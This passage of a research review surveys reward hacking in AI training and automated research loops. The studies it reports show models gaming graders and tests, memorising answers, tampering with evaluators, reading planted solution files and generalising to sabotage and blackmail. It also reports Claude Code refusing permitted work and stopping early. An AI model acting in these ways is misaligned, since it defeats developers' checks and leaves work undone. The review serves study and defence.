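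The same trend appeared, on average, in 14 coding evaluations where the choice was a matter of style, such as single or double quotation marks. There was little or no trend in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. This is good evidence that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular. But the strength of the trend varied between tasks, and the snapshots are not the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers also tried to keep the documents from differing in ways that made one side more persuasive, but could not rule this out.

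Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by van der Weij and colleagues in December 2026, gives a mathematical reason why training might favour such a habit. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. For example, suppose training lasts 100 rounds, spread evenly over 20 environments, and each round in which a habit works multiplies its odds by 1.1. The odds of a habit that works in only one environment rise by 61% over its five rounds, while the odds of one that works in all 20 rise about 14,000-fold over 100 rounds.

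More varied training is a standard remedy for a model that has learned a narrow trick, but it also gives reward-seeking an advantage over narrow tricks. It gives the same advantage to every general habit, including reading the instructions carefully and solving the problem. Whether reward-seeking also gains an advantage over honest work depends on how often the graders reward something the developers didn't want.

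Reward-seeking also makes low hacking rates harder to interpret, because a model that aims for its grader's approval may behave well in a test of cheating if it recognises the test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user. They chose such examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common this behaviour is, or that it explains any of the low rates in Gray Swan's test.

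### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to hack coding tasks can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model information about possible hacks and trained it by reinforcement learning on hackable coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. As the model began to hack, its misbehaviour scores rose on all six evaluations, although the training had not rewarded those other behaviours. In one evaluation, it tried to sabotage AI safety research in 12% of runs. According to Rogero, later training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

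One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that the shortcut was permitted. The model still learned to hack, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to disregard what people want when it cheats against its instructions, but not when the instructions allow the shortcut. Rogero notes that the reason the method works is still poorly understood.

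In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could score only by hacking. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. They also misbehaved more in other tests, which included opportunities to blackmail somebody and to frame a colleague, while models that never learned to hack showed no such increase. When the training prompt permitted hacking, the models that learned to hack misbehaved about as much in these other tests as models that hadn't learned to.

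Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could protect a model in advance, without controlling its later training. They first trained it on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model seemed convinced, since it defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks. Yet after learning to hack, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Its scores in individual runs were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. Training a model to say that hacking is fine evidently does not have the same effect as giving it permission in the prompt.

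Results from other follow-ups are more mixed. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues in which permission had no measurable benefit for the models tested. The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models that were trained on fairly harmless hacks and then also hacked in situations where this meant causing serious harm and evading oversight. It warns that the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

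In *Investigating reward hacking*, the open research group EleutherAI reports that it was harder than expected to get models to learn to hack through reinforcement learning, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. OpenAI's gpt-oss models carried hacking over from one coding problem to another much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, which tended not to. How far a hack spreads therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the training, so a result from one model family may not hold for another.

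Even when giving a model permission to hack works, it only limits the spread of bad behaviour. The model given permission in Jose and Stastny's experiment still hacked its tests almost every time, so its developers would have a model that otherwise behaved well but hadn't learned to solve the problems.

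## Automated improvement loops: research agents and language-model judges

An agent that cheats on one test spoils one program, but cheating in an automated research loop can also affect later work. The agent may make hundreds of changes in a row, each building on the last, and often nobody looks at them until the end.

Many of these loops follow autoresearch, a small design that Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, released in 2026. It has three main files. The agent may edit only the first, a script of about 630 lines that trains a small language model on one graphics processor. The second prepares the data and contains the scoring function. A person writes and revises the third, which holds instructions in plain English. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on, so lower is better. Each training run lasts five minutes,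 so the agent can do at most 12 an hour.

*Autoresearch*, a guide to the code, describes the cycle:

1. The agent reads the instructions.
2. It chooses a change to try, such as a deeper network.
3. It edits the training script and saves the new version in git, which keeps a history of the code.
4. It runs the script and reads the score from the log.
5. If the score improved, the agent records "keep" and builds on the new version. Otherwise it restores the old version and records "discard".

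Most of the failures in earlier sections can occur in this cycle. Step 5 keeps any change that improves the score, including useless changes that had a lucky run, and it selects on the same validation text every time. It also attributes the whole gain to the edit. If another program slowed the computer during one run, the next run will get through more training in its five minutes, whatever the agent changed. The score doesn't measure memory use, readability or how the model would do after a week of training, so the agent has little reason to protect them. The training script that the agent edits also calls the scoring function and prints the result, so only the instructions stop the agent from printing a better number or removing the time limit.

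### The same agents with the loophole open and closed

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran a loop of this kind for a service that checks people's memorisation of the Quran. The program that the loop tries to improve receives a speech-recognition transcript and must work out which verses the person recited and which words belong to each, or reject the recording if it isn't a recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates on these three tasks, so zero is perfect, and an empty program that rejects everything scores 2.

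The researchers gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, the same empty program and the same instructions, three times each. Each run could last 30 experiments or an hour. In the first study, the loop scored each program on the recordings the agent was working with, and the error report printed the correct verse numbers.

| Agent | Best score in each run | Experiments | Verse numbers in the final code |
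|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.0875, 0.0852, 0.0621 | 13, 12, 13 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Codex | 0.0061, 0.0101, 0.0050 | 30, 16, 22 | 39, 19, 41 |

All six programs used much the same method. After 13 experiments, the Codex runs were only modestly ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044. Codex got much of the rest of its lead by memorising answers. One of its programs contained a table that mapped a particular garbled transcript directly to its verse number. Two Codex runs scored better than the answer key, which scored about 0.008 because two of its rows were inconsistent.

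The instructions did not forbid special rules for single recordings, but Claude Code refused to write them and called its remaining errors "structurally unwinnable". It also gave up early, although the instructions told agents to continue until about 15 experiments had brought no improvement.

For the second study, the researchers made four changes at once. They set aside 107 recordings and let the loop use the other 151, told the agents about the split, removed the correct answers from the error reports, and gave each run a fresh copy of the project. The fresh copies became necessary after a Codex run read a Claude run's unfinished solution through the shared git history. Claude Code had also twice left notes for "future runs" in its permanent memory.

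| Run | Experiments | Visible score | Held-out score | Held-out score, recitations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 12 | 0.0441 | 0.0796 | 0.0796 |
| Claude Code 2 | 7 | 0.0982 | 0.1534 | 0.1534 |
| Claude Code 3 | 8 | 0.0661 | 0.1306 | 0.1306 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.0075 | 0.0869 | 0.0869 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.0451 | 0.5882 | 0.0882 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0.0793 |

This time none of the programs contained memorised verse numbers. Codex still lowered the visible score to about 0.008 in two runs, roughly a tenth of what the same programs scored on held-out recordings. The extra tuning seems to have neither helped nor hurt, because the Codex run that stopped after 8 experiments did about as well on the held-out recordings as the two longer runs.

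Codex was also more accurate than Claude Code on held-out recitations, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121, although the researchers had expected its solutions to transfer badly. Its one very bad total, 0.5882, came from accepting one of the only two held-out recordings that were not recitations, which added 0.5. That recording also explains most of why the gap between visible and held-out scores was 4.5 times as large for Codex as for Claude Code. Without it, the gaps average 0.065 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code.

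The study can't show which of the four changes stopped the memorising. Askarbekuly and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their conclusion they credit "one paragraph of disclosure". Removing the answers from the error reports may have mattered more.

The loop did produce a better program, and the best one now runs in the service. It scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, compared with 0.760 for the version the team had built by hand over months. Here too, one recording accounts for much of the apparent tenfold improvement. On recitations alone the scores are 0.079 and 0.26, so the new program makes about a third as many errors. The team also chose it for its held-out score, so 0.079 slightly overstates its performance.

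### Metric fixation at Amazon

In the Quran study, a held-out test was enough to expose the memorised answers, but it would not have helped if the score had measured the wrong thing on every recording. Chandran, Kim and colleagues ran into this problem during twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments on Amazon's book recommendations, described in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026). They use the term "metric fixation" for an agent's failure to ask whether its metric is the right one, whether the targets are feasible or whether the trade-offs make sense.

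It appeared in a system that sorts books into a hierarchy of clusters, like shelves within the sections of a shop. The score, weighted coherence, measures how similar the books in a cluster are, averaged over three levels of the hierarchy. The agent raised the score by allowing many more clusters. At the deeper levels, clusters shrank to single books, which made them perfectly coherent but useless for browsing.

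The team limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether clusters were usable. Three practices then reduced the problem:

- They reported several metrics to the agent, though it still had one main target.
- They explained in the written instructions why each metric mattered to the later stages of the system.
- A person inspected the results between runs and added competing criteria.

Still, in 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, no version met the targets for coherence, genre purity and cluster size together. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the targets inherently conflict, which is plausible, though 150 failures don't prove it. The agent also didn't always follow written instructions. It tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although the instructions ruled out trying this again because it caused overfitting.

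The same system raised its coherence score from 0.348 to 0.735, where random assignment scores 0.26. It is hard to say how much of this gain is real, because most of it came in the first phase and was partly due to allowing more clusters.

The gains in the team's other system look more reliable. It places books in a mathematical space so that a book's nearest neighbours can serve as recommendations. Its score is the share of cases in which the six nearest neighbours of a purchased book include the customer's next purchase. Engineers had spent four weeks getting this to 3.79%, and the loop reached 6.90%. The 6.90% comes from the best of 11 test dates. The average across all 11, 6.18%, is a fairer figure and is still 1.63 times the engineers' result.

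The agent also noticed that the system covered only about 17% of the catalogue, because most books had no record of being bought with another. It proposed placing the rest by their text alone, which expanded coverage 5.8-fold. This didn't raise the score, so a strict rule of keeping only changes that did might have discarded it. The metric ignored five-sixths of the catalogue, though Chandran and colleagues say that the system could not show metric fixation because it had only one metric. The agent's instructions never mentioned coverage, and it could see the omission only because the team had given it statistics about the data pipeline.

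Chandran and colleagues did not check either score against what customers did. They chose both because the scores correlate with the metrics the team uses on the live service. Trials with customers are under way.

### Loops that worked, and why

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,197 experiments that agents ran on three public training scripts, without human help during the search. The 45 changes that survived lowered the loss of a small language model by 0.81%, raised another model's benchmark score by 38.7% (from 0.1618 to 0.2244), and cut the time needed to train an image classifier by 4.59%. The benchmark score rose so much because one agent replaced slow code for part of the network, and later agents used the time this saved to train on more text.

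Ning and colleagues attribute the agents' improvements to a scorer that the training script can't rewrite, a limit on the resources each experiment uses, and results that come back soon enough to guide the next experiment. For example, an outside program measured the image script's running time. A run also counted only if the classifier reached 96% accuracy, so agents couldn't make the script faster by letting accuracy fall below that level. A shared record of past experiments helped too. In 200 experiments on the first script, agents with the record found 16 improvements, and agents without it found 3.

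Before the search, the researchers also ran the unchanged image script on their own machines. It took 26.36 seconds, compared with a published time of 27.3 seconds. Had they used the published time as the baseline, they would have credited the agents with a 7.9% speed-up. The smallest gains may still include some luck, because the loop made its selections using the same scores that the paper reports.

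In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched for a cheaper harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages what it reads. Before starting, they fixed the measures of ability and cost and set limits on how far ability could fall, none of which the optimising agent could change. Each candidate had to stay within those limits and improve at least one measure of cost. The search used 535 tasks, and the researchers kept a separate benchmark, EdgeBench, out of it as a final test. They dropped any candidate that failed this test instead of letting the loop repair it.

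The resulting harness used 45–49% fewer tokens than Pi, the starting harness, and cost about a third less to run. Its average score was about 6% lower with both models tested, which Liu and colleagues describe as comparable performance. Some drop should be expected when a search rewards savings and tolerates a limited drop in score. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4, the new harness solved 15 of 63 tasks and Pi solved 18, a difference that could be due to chance.

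Liu and colleagues also present two versions that score 5.3% and 12.8% higher than Pi. These two gains are probably overstated, because they used the held-out test, EdgeBench, to choose the best of four single changes for each model.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a visible score can mislead. Claude Code had up to 48 hours to improve an agent that carries out command-line tasks. The agent's score rose from 58.3% to 75.0% on 36 visible tasks, equivalent to six more tasks, but only from 69.8% to 71.7% on 53 held-out tasks, equivalent to one more. The researchers' own system, Arbor, reached only 72.2% on the visible tasks but 77.4% on the held-out ones. However, Arbor had an advantage over Claude Code because it accepts a change only if the change improves the held-out score, which made the held-out tasks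 part of its search.

### What a lock on the scorer prevents

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measures the effect of locking the evaluation. Its agents try to improve a machine-learning program in a folder that also contains the evaluation script and the test data. An agent can cheat by changing how the script computes the score or by letting the program train on the test data. The paper tests two defences, separately and together. One computes the score with a clean copy of the evaluation code outside the folder, and the other blocks access to the test data during training.

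With no defence, scripted attacks using either kind of cheating succeeded every time. Each defence stopped one kind but had no effect on the other. Together, the two defences stopped all 120 attacks for each model.

Agents without a script tampered with the evaluation in half their runs and never touched the test data. The clean copy reduced successful tampering to zero. It raised the median running time by 25–31% with these agents, but full protection added only about 2% in control runs without edits. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the extra time to additional checks and repeated evaluations.

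The tampering rate is weak evidence about current agents. The study tested TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion. It counted any edit that altered the evaluation as an attempt, though models this weak may have edited the file without any plan. The rate was also exactly half for both models. The study used two types of agent equally often, so perhaps one type always edited the file and the other never did. The results on the defences are more useful because they don't depend on how often a particular model cheats.

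Locking the evaluator also does not fix weaknesses in the measure itself. The scorer in the Quran study was read-only, and Codex still memorised the answers. Chandran and colleagues argue that their agents could not game the metric because they could not edit the evaluator, but the agent that multiplied the clusters did not need to edit it.

### When the scorer is a language model

Much work, such as essays, advice and reports, has no test suite, so developers often have a language model score it against a rubric. Lema wrote about this kind of loop. Nobody can fully prevent the candidate from influencing its own score, because the judge has to read the candidate and its wording can sway the judge.

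*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, by Akhbari (2026), uses the term evaluative taste for how closely a system's scores match true quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks the mismatch down:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

The proxy score equals the goal plus a discrepancy, which consists of noise and bias. The bias includes higher scores for long answers, flattery and answers that assert their own quality. Because bias rewards the same features every time, while noise varies between readings, a loop can build those features up.

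Suppose a judge uses a rubric to score drafts out of 100, and a draft's score and actual quality are both 50. Fixing either of its two faults adds 3 points to both. Adding a confident summary raises the score by 2 points but lowers the quality by 0.75. A loop that always takes the highest-scoring revision fixes the faults in the first two rounds, bringing both the score and the quality to 56. It then adds a summary in each of the next eight rounds, which raises the score to 72 and lowers the quality back to 50.

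In practice, language-model judges do reward empty assurances. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned credit by claiming to be correct. When the researchers told the judge not to accept such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content, the mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of this very large fall could reflect a judge that had become too strict. At one stage of training, all eight answers to the same prompt got full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the rubric no longer distinguished between them.

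*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by He and others in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Mahmoud and others found that models learned to meet the literal wording of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers fell.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks this by grading the same answers every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger model from another family. It measures the share of criteria that the first judge accepts and the second rejects. If one judge is always half a point too generous, all its scores shift by the same amount, so this bias can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. But if both judges favour long answers, their scores may rise together while the answers get worse.

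Judges also make this mistake when assessing agents' work, for example when an agent politely confirms a booking that failed. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter judge on customer-service conversations whose real outcomes they knew (*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*). The judge passed 17.3% of the failed attempts with a general rubric and 11.5% with one the researchers had refined using known outcomes. The rate fell by a third, not by roughly half as Quinn and colleagues describe it, and the difference comes from only three conversations.

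A model judging prose can be wrong from the first round. In the blog post *on slop 1*, a model wrote five versions of a paragraph and a model judge picked the best, but the blogger found the winner worse than the original. In a blind comparison of human paragraphs with model rewrites, the blogger preferred the human text 90% of the time, while the judge chose it 5% of the time. Generating more candidates would probably have made the result worse. The post suggests that the judge had learned from the style it was supposed to filter out.

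The same writer then built a loop that did better, using two graders. The first was a simple program that counted stock phrases and other signs of machine prose. The second was a panel of model critics, each checking for one kind of reasoning error. In a blind test on 40 new paragraphs, the writer preferred the loop's output to a single rewrite by a leading model, and liked it about as much as the human originals. This is weak evidence, because the writer was the only reader and recognised some of the paragraphs. But it suggests that model judges are more useful when asked narrow questions than when asked for an overall verdict.

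### Lema's safeguards

Lema proposed a remedy six weeks before publishing the flyer story, in *The 4-Part Loop That Eliminates AI Slop* (2026). The user supplies a document describing good work, and a model turns it into a rubric that describes concretely what earns a 2, a 5, an 8 and a 10. The other three parts are a fresh judge, targeted revision and a stop rule. Lema gives no measurements of how well they work.

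The fresh judge sees only the rubric and the current version because, Lema argues, a judge that has seen earlier drafts starts to reward improvement instead of quality. That is plausible, but withholding the earlier drafts doesn't change the judge's preferences. In rubric-based training, the judge's score typically depends only on the prompt, the answer and the rubric, so the judge is already fresh in Lema's sense, and models still learn to exploit it. A judge from another model family may help more, and Lema elsewhere recommends a differently built judge. The rubric also includes an instruction not to reward length or effort. Asking the judge to quote evidence for each score, as in *OPD Before RL*, would make that instruction harder to ignore.

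In targeted revision, the writer addresses only the judge's top three complaints, which protects good passages from needless rewriting. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of always working on whatever currently adds the most value, which requires the rubric to include everything that matters. But if a complaint reflects the judge's taste rather than a real fault, targeted revision moves the text towards that taste more efficiently than random changes would.

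The loop ends after ten rounds, when the total improves by less than 3% across two consecutive rounds, or when any criterion falls by 2 points or more. In the last case, it also restores the previous version. This third condition is the most valuable because it catches a text that becomes smoother while losing something the rubric measures. Amazon's team needed a similar check on its clusters.

But every trigger relies on the judge's own scores. In the summaries example, the total keeps growing by about 3% a round and no criterion falls, so nothing stops the loop before the tenth round, by which point all the real improvement has been lost. A criterion that loses 1 point a round would also go undetected, because the rule compares each version only with the previous one. Comparing each version with the best version so far would fix that.

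Fresh judges can also set off the last trigger by accident. If the errors are independent and a judge's score for each criterion varies between readings with a standard deviation of 1 point, an unchanged text has about a 56% chance of appearing to drop by 2 points or more on at least one of ten criteria. With a standard deviation of half a point, the chance is about 2%. A user can measure this noise by having several fresh judges score the first draft before the loop starts.

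The instructions end with a blind comparison of the first draft and the recommended one, made without the rubric. This is the only safeguard that could reveal a fault the rubric doesn't cover. Lema's prompt assigns it to the AI system that ran the loop, which can identify each draft and may share the judge's preferences. A person who reads both drafts without labels would be a better choice. In *on slop 1*, reading the 40 paragraphs this way took about an hour.

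## Telling a real gain from a gain on the score alone

A person can find out whether a loop improved the text by comparing two unlabelled drafts, but few people have time to do that after every round. There are several quicker checks, but each catches only some failures, and all need evidence from outside the score.

### Decoupling without decline

To define decoupling exactly, take the change in the score and the change in the goal in each round of a loop. The two are coupled if the goal tends to gain more in the rounds where the score gains more. They have decoupled when the correlation between these changes started out positive and has fallen to zero. Whether the goal is rising is a separate matter, because a correlation ignores averages. Suppose two loops have reached this point in their work:

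| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score, both loops | +2 | +2 | +6 | +6 | +16 | |
| Change in goal, loop A | +1 | +3 | +1 | +3 | +8 | 0 |
| Change in goal, loop B | −3 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −8 | 1 |

Loop A's score has decoupled from the quality of its work, so it no longer helps anyone choose between changes, but the work still improves by 8 points. In loop B, the score and the quality of the work are perfectly correlated, yet every round makes the work worse.

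Selection among candidates can have the same result as loop A. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, the candidates that pass keep getting better as the cut-off rises, but nearly all of them score just above it, so their scores are little help in telling which is best.

Loops A and B report the same four gains, so nobody could tell them apart by the score. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in an experiment at Meta, described in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They asked an agent to write benchmarks that other models would find hard, and scored each version by how badly those models did. A bad result could mean that the problems were hard, impossible or wrongly marked. In one run, the main solver scored 47.4 on the fifth version, its lowest score so far, but a reviewing model rejected that version because its tasks weren't feasible. The loop went back to the third version, and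 the solver's score fell to 43.5 by the eighth, which passed every check. The same model, Muse Spark 1.1, wrote, solved and reviewed the benchmarks, so the reviewer may have missed the same flaws as the writer.

An odd-looking score can at least prompt someone to investigate. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a training run at the AI company Poolside whose score on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%. That would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. Its scores on other benchmarks didn't show the same jump, and the cause turned out to be git history left in the task files, which can include the later fix. If the same exploit had raised the score by half a point a week, it might have gone unnoticed.

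### Held-out tests and a model judge

A held-out test checks the same goal with cases that the loop never sees or selects on. If the score rises by 10 points and the held-out result by 2, most of the gain is probably not real. Held-out testing worked well on the Quran service, where it showed that Codex's extra tuning was worth little. However, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that held-out tests added little to a model judge.

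Researchers gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the visible tests and the script that ran them, and could read or edit both. The researchers had held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10, without telling the agents. They treated a program as suspicious if it passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test.

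This rule flagged 14 programs. Seven were hacks, such as programs with the expected answers written into them. Three were heuristics, which work on many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. One example is a program that always returns 0 when the input is large. The other four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The rule missed three heuristics from Claude Code that passed every test, visible and hidden. It also can't flag an agent that writes a few expected answers into its program but still fails a visible test, which happened as well.

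The judge, GPT-5, read each problem and the submitted program. On the 145 problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and had no known misses in the programs of the two agents used to check it. On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contained errors, and people could reasonably disagree about what counted as a hack.

The evidence for trusting judges is limited because the data for assessing them contained only 12 hacks. GPT-5 missed two, both on a problem with a wrong test case, which is consistent with a true miss rate of about 5% to 45%. People also reviewed mainly the programs that at least one method had flagged, so they would probably have missed a hack that fooled every method.

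Other researchers find held-out tests more informative, partly because their tests differ more from the visible ones. Gabor and colleagues drew both sets from the same collection, so a shortcut that works across the collection passes both. A small set of hidden tests can also miss occasional failures, since a program that fails on one input in 20 has a 60% chance of passing ten tests. Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests instead combined features that the visible tests had mostly checked one at a time. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* similarly compares an easily computed score with performance on held-out real tasks.

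The judge's task was also easy, because contest programs are short and a list of stored answers stands out. Gabor and colleagues point out that judges in the *ImpossibleBench* study did much worse on problems from large software projects than on contest problems.

The two methods also measure different things. The held-out tests flagged four honest programs, which were false alarms for researchers counting hacks but correct results for anyone checking whether the programs work. NIST takes the second view of cheating in evaluations. It holds that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. Held-out tests can therefore give a good estimate of how much of an average gain is real, but they are a poor way to decide which agent cheated.

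### A moving correlation

If a loop records a trusted measure alongside its score, its developers can watch the correlation between the two during training. A trusted measure is one that people accept as close to the goal but don't optimise, often because it is slow or expensive. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, define the Goodhart Divergence Metric as

GDM at time t = correlation(proxy, trusted measure) over the most recent W answers.

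They used a window of W = 128. They say that a healthy score has a GDM near 1, and that a drift to zero or below is a warning.

They tried it on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model they trained to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded the number of citations and legal terms and the length of the answer, but ignored whether the answer was right. The trusted measure was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

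During training the average proxy score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the GDM stayed near zero and ended at −0.020. On 320 new questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a recognisable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long, and by the second half of training they averaged 250. Since the instructions asked for the answer at the end, the limit may have cut it off. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but the 65.7% figure is based on only about 35 answers.

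The final GDM is indistinguishable from zero, because a correlation over 128 unrelated pairs has a standard error of about 0.09. It is also weak evidence of decoupling, because the GDM was near zero for most of training, and in a smaller sample from before training, answers that looked more lawyerly were already slightly less likely to be correct. Looking lawyerly was apparently never a sign of correctness, so the metric identified a proxy that was bad from the start, as a check on the blue flyers would have done in the first week.

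The GDM also didn't show how bad the collapse was, because the trusted measure itself hardly moved. Before training, 50% of answers were right and 40% wrong, for an average score of 0.10. Afterwards, about 7.2% were right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.03. A model that stops answering loses little on this scale, so a developer would need to watch the share of questions answered correctly as well as the correlation. These results come from one model and one training run.

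A moving correlation is most useful when the score starts out informative and the trusted measure is quick enough to compute often. If an expert takes 20 minutes to grade an answer, grading one window of 128 answers takes about 43 hours.

### Experts and real work

Experts can grade a sample of the work. They may notice problems that the score doesn't measure, as METR's maintainers did with code that passed its tests. But a small sample can miss rare failures, and work that looks professional can fool experts.

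In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a comparison of this kind by Epoch AI, a research group that also combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI ability. In November 2026, Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the index.

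*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round of 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The previous versions of both models scored 65% in that round, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points at this work and OpenAI's didn't improve.

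The gap doesn't show that anyone gamed the index. An average can hide real differences in what models are good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the previous GPT model an overall score of 166 and the previous Claude model 164, but on software engineering alone Claude led by 167 to 164. Epoch's sample is also small, with only 11 tasks, so each is worth about 9 points of the average. If one model fully succeeded on two tasks that the other completely failed, those two tasks alone would produce a gap of about 18 points.

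Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores and real work diverge. Benchmarks often compare new models with old ones instead of with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the benchmarks, which is the only one of the three reasons that resembles gaming.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that METR's maintainers helped to assess, shows that a benchmark can fail in two opposite ways at once. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

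Some tests rejected correct work. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The reviews found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular details of the solution. One required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The 59.4% rate applies to these difficult problems, not to the whole benchmark. Still, a model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

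Models had also been trained on some of the solutions. The problems come from public projects, which many developers use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled that a parameter required by the tests had appeared in a later version of the software.

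A correct answer to an almost impossible question is one of the few benchmark results that are themselves a warning. But because the flawed tests lower scores and the leaked solutions raise them, we can't separate the two effects from the total score. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found less contamination, but Poolside's model exploited the git history on that benchmark.

If models can look up answers during a test, the tester can apply the idea behind eBay's experiment and cut off their access. NIST reports that Scale AI, an evaluation company, found models searching the internet for benchmark answers. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%.

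### Planted shortcuts

A tester can plant a shortcut and record whether the agent takes it, instead of deciding afterwards whether the agent cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) sets out this method for text games. The designer lists the possible hacks in advance, and for each one a program returns 1 if an action triggers it and 0 otherwise, so the test needs no judge.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied it to 89 tasks in which an agent works through a computer's command line. They added a folder called "admin" with the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left it there by mistake. A program logged every access to the planted files. Five agents attempted each task under five sets of instructions, and 2,183 runs finished. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the files under four of the five sets:

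| Agent | No warning | General warning | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |

The general warning said that the environment might contain a vulnerability and told the agent to avoid it. Roth and colleagues consider this the most realistic condition, because a developer usually can't name a loophole that nobody has found yet. The warning roughly halved the rate for four agents, but Gemini's rate went up.

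The paper calls its rates a lower bound, since an agent that cheats in any other way counts as honest. But the rates could also be too high. The log shows that an agent opened a file, not that it used the contents, so a search through every file in the working directory might count as cheating. The note in the folder, as printed in the paper, explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The columns with explicit bans are better evidence of misconduct, though bans can be ambiguous too. In one run, GLM-5.2 ran the solution script, then reasoned that this might be allowed because the instruction only forbade reading.

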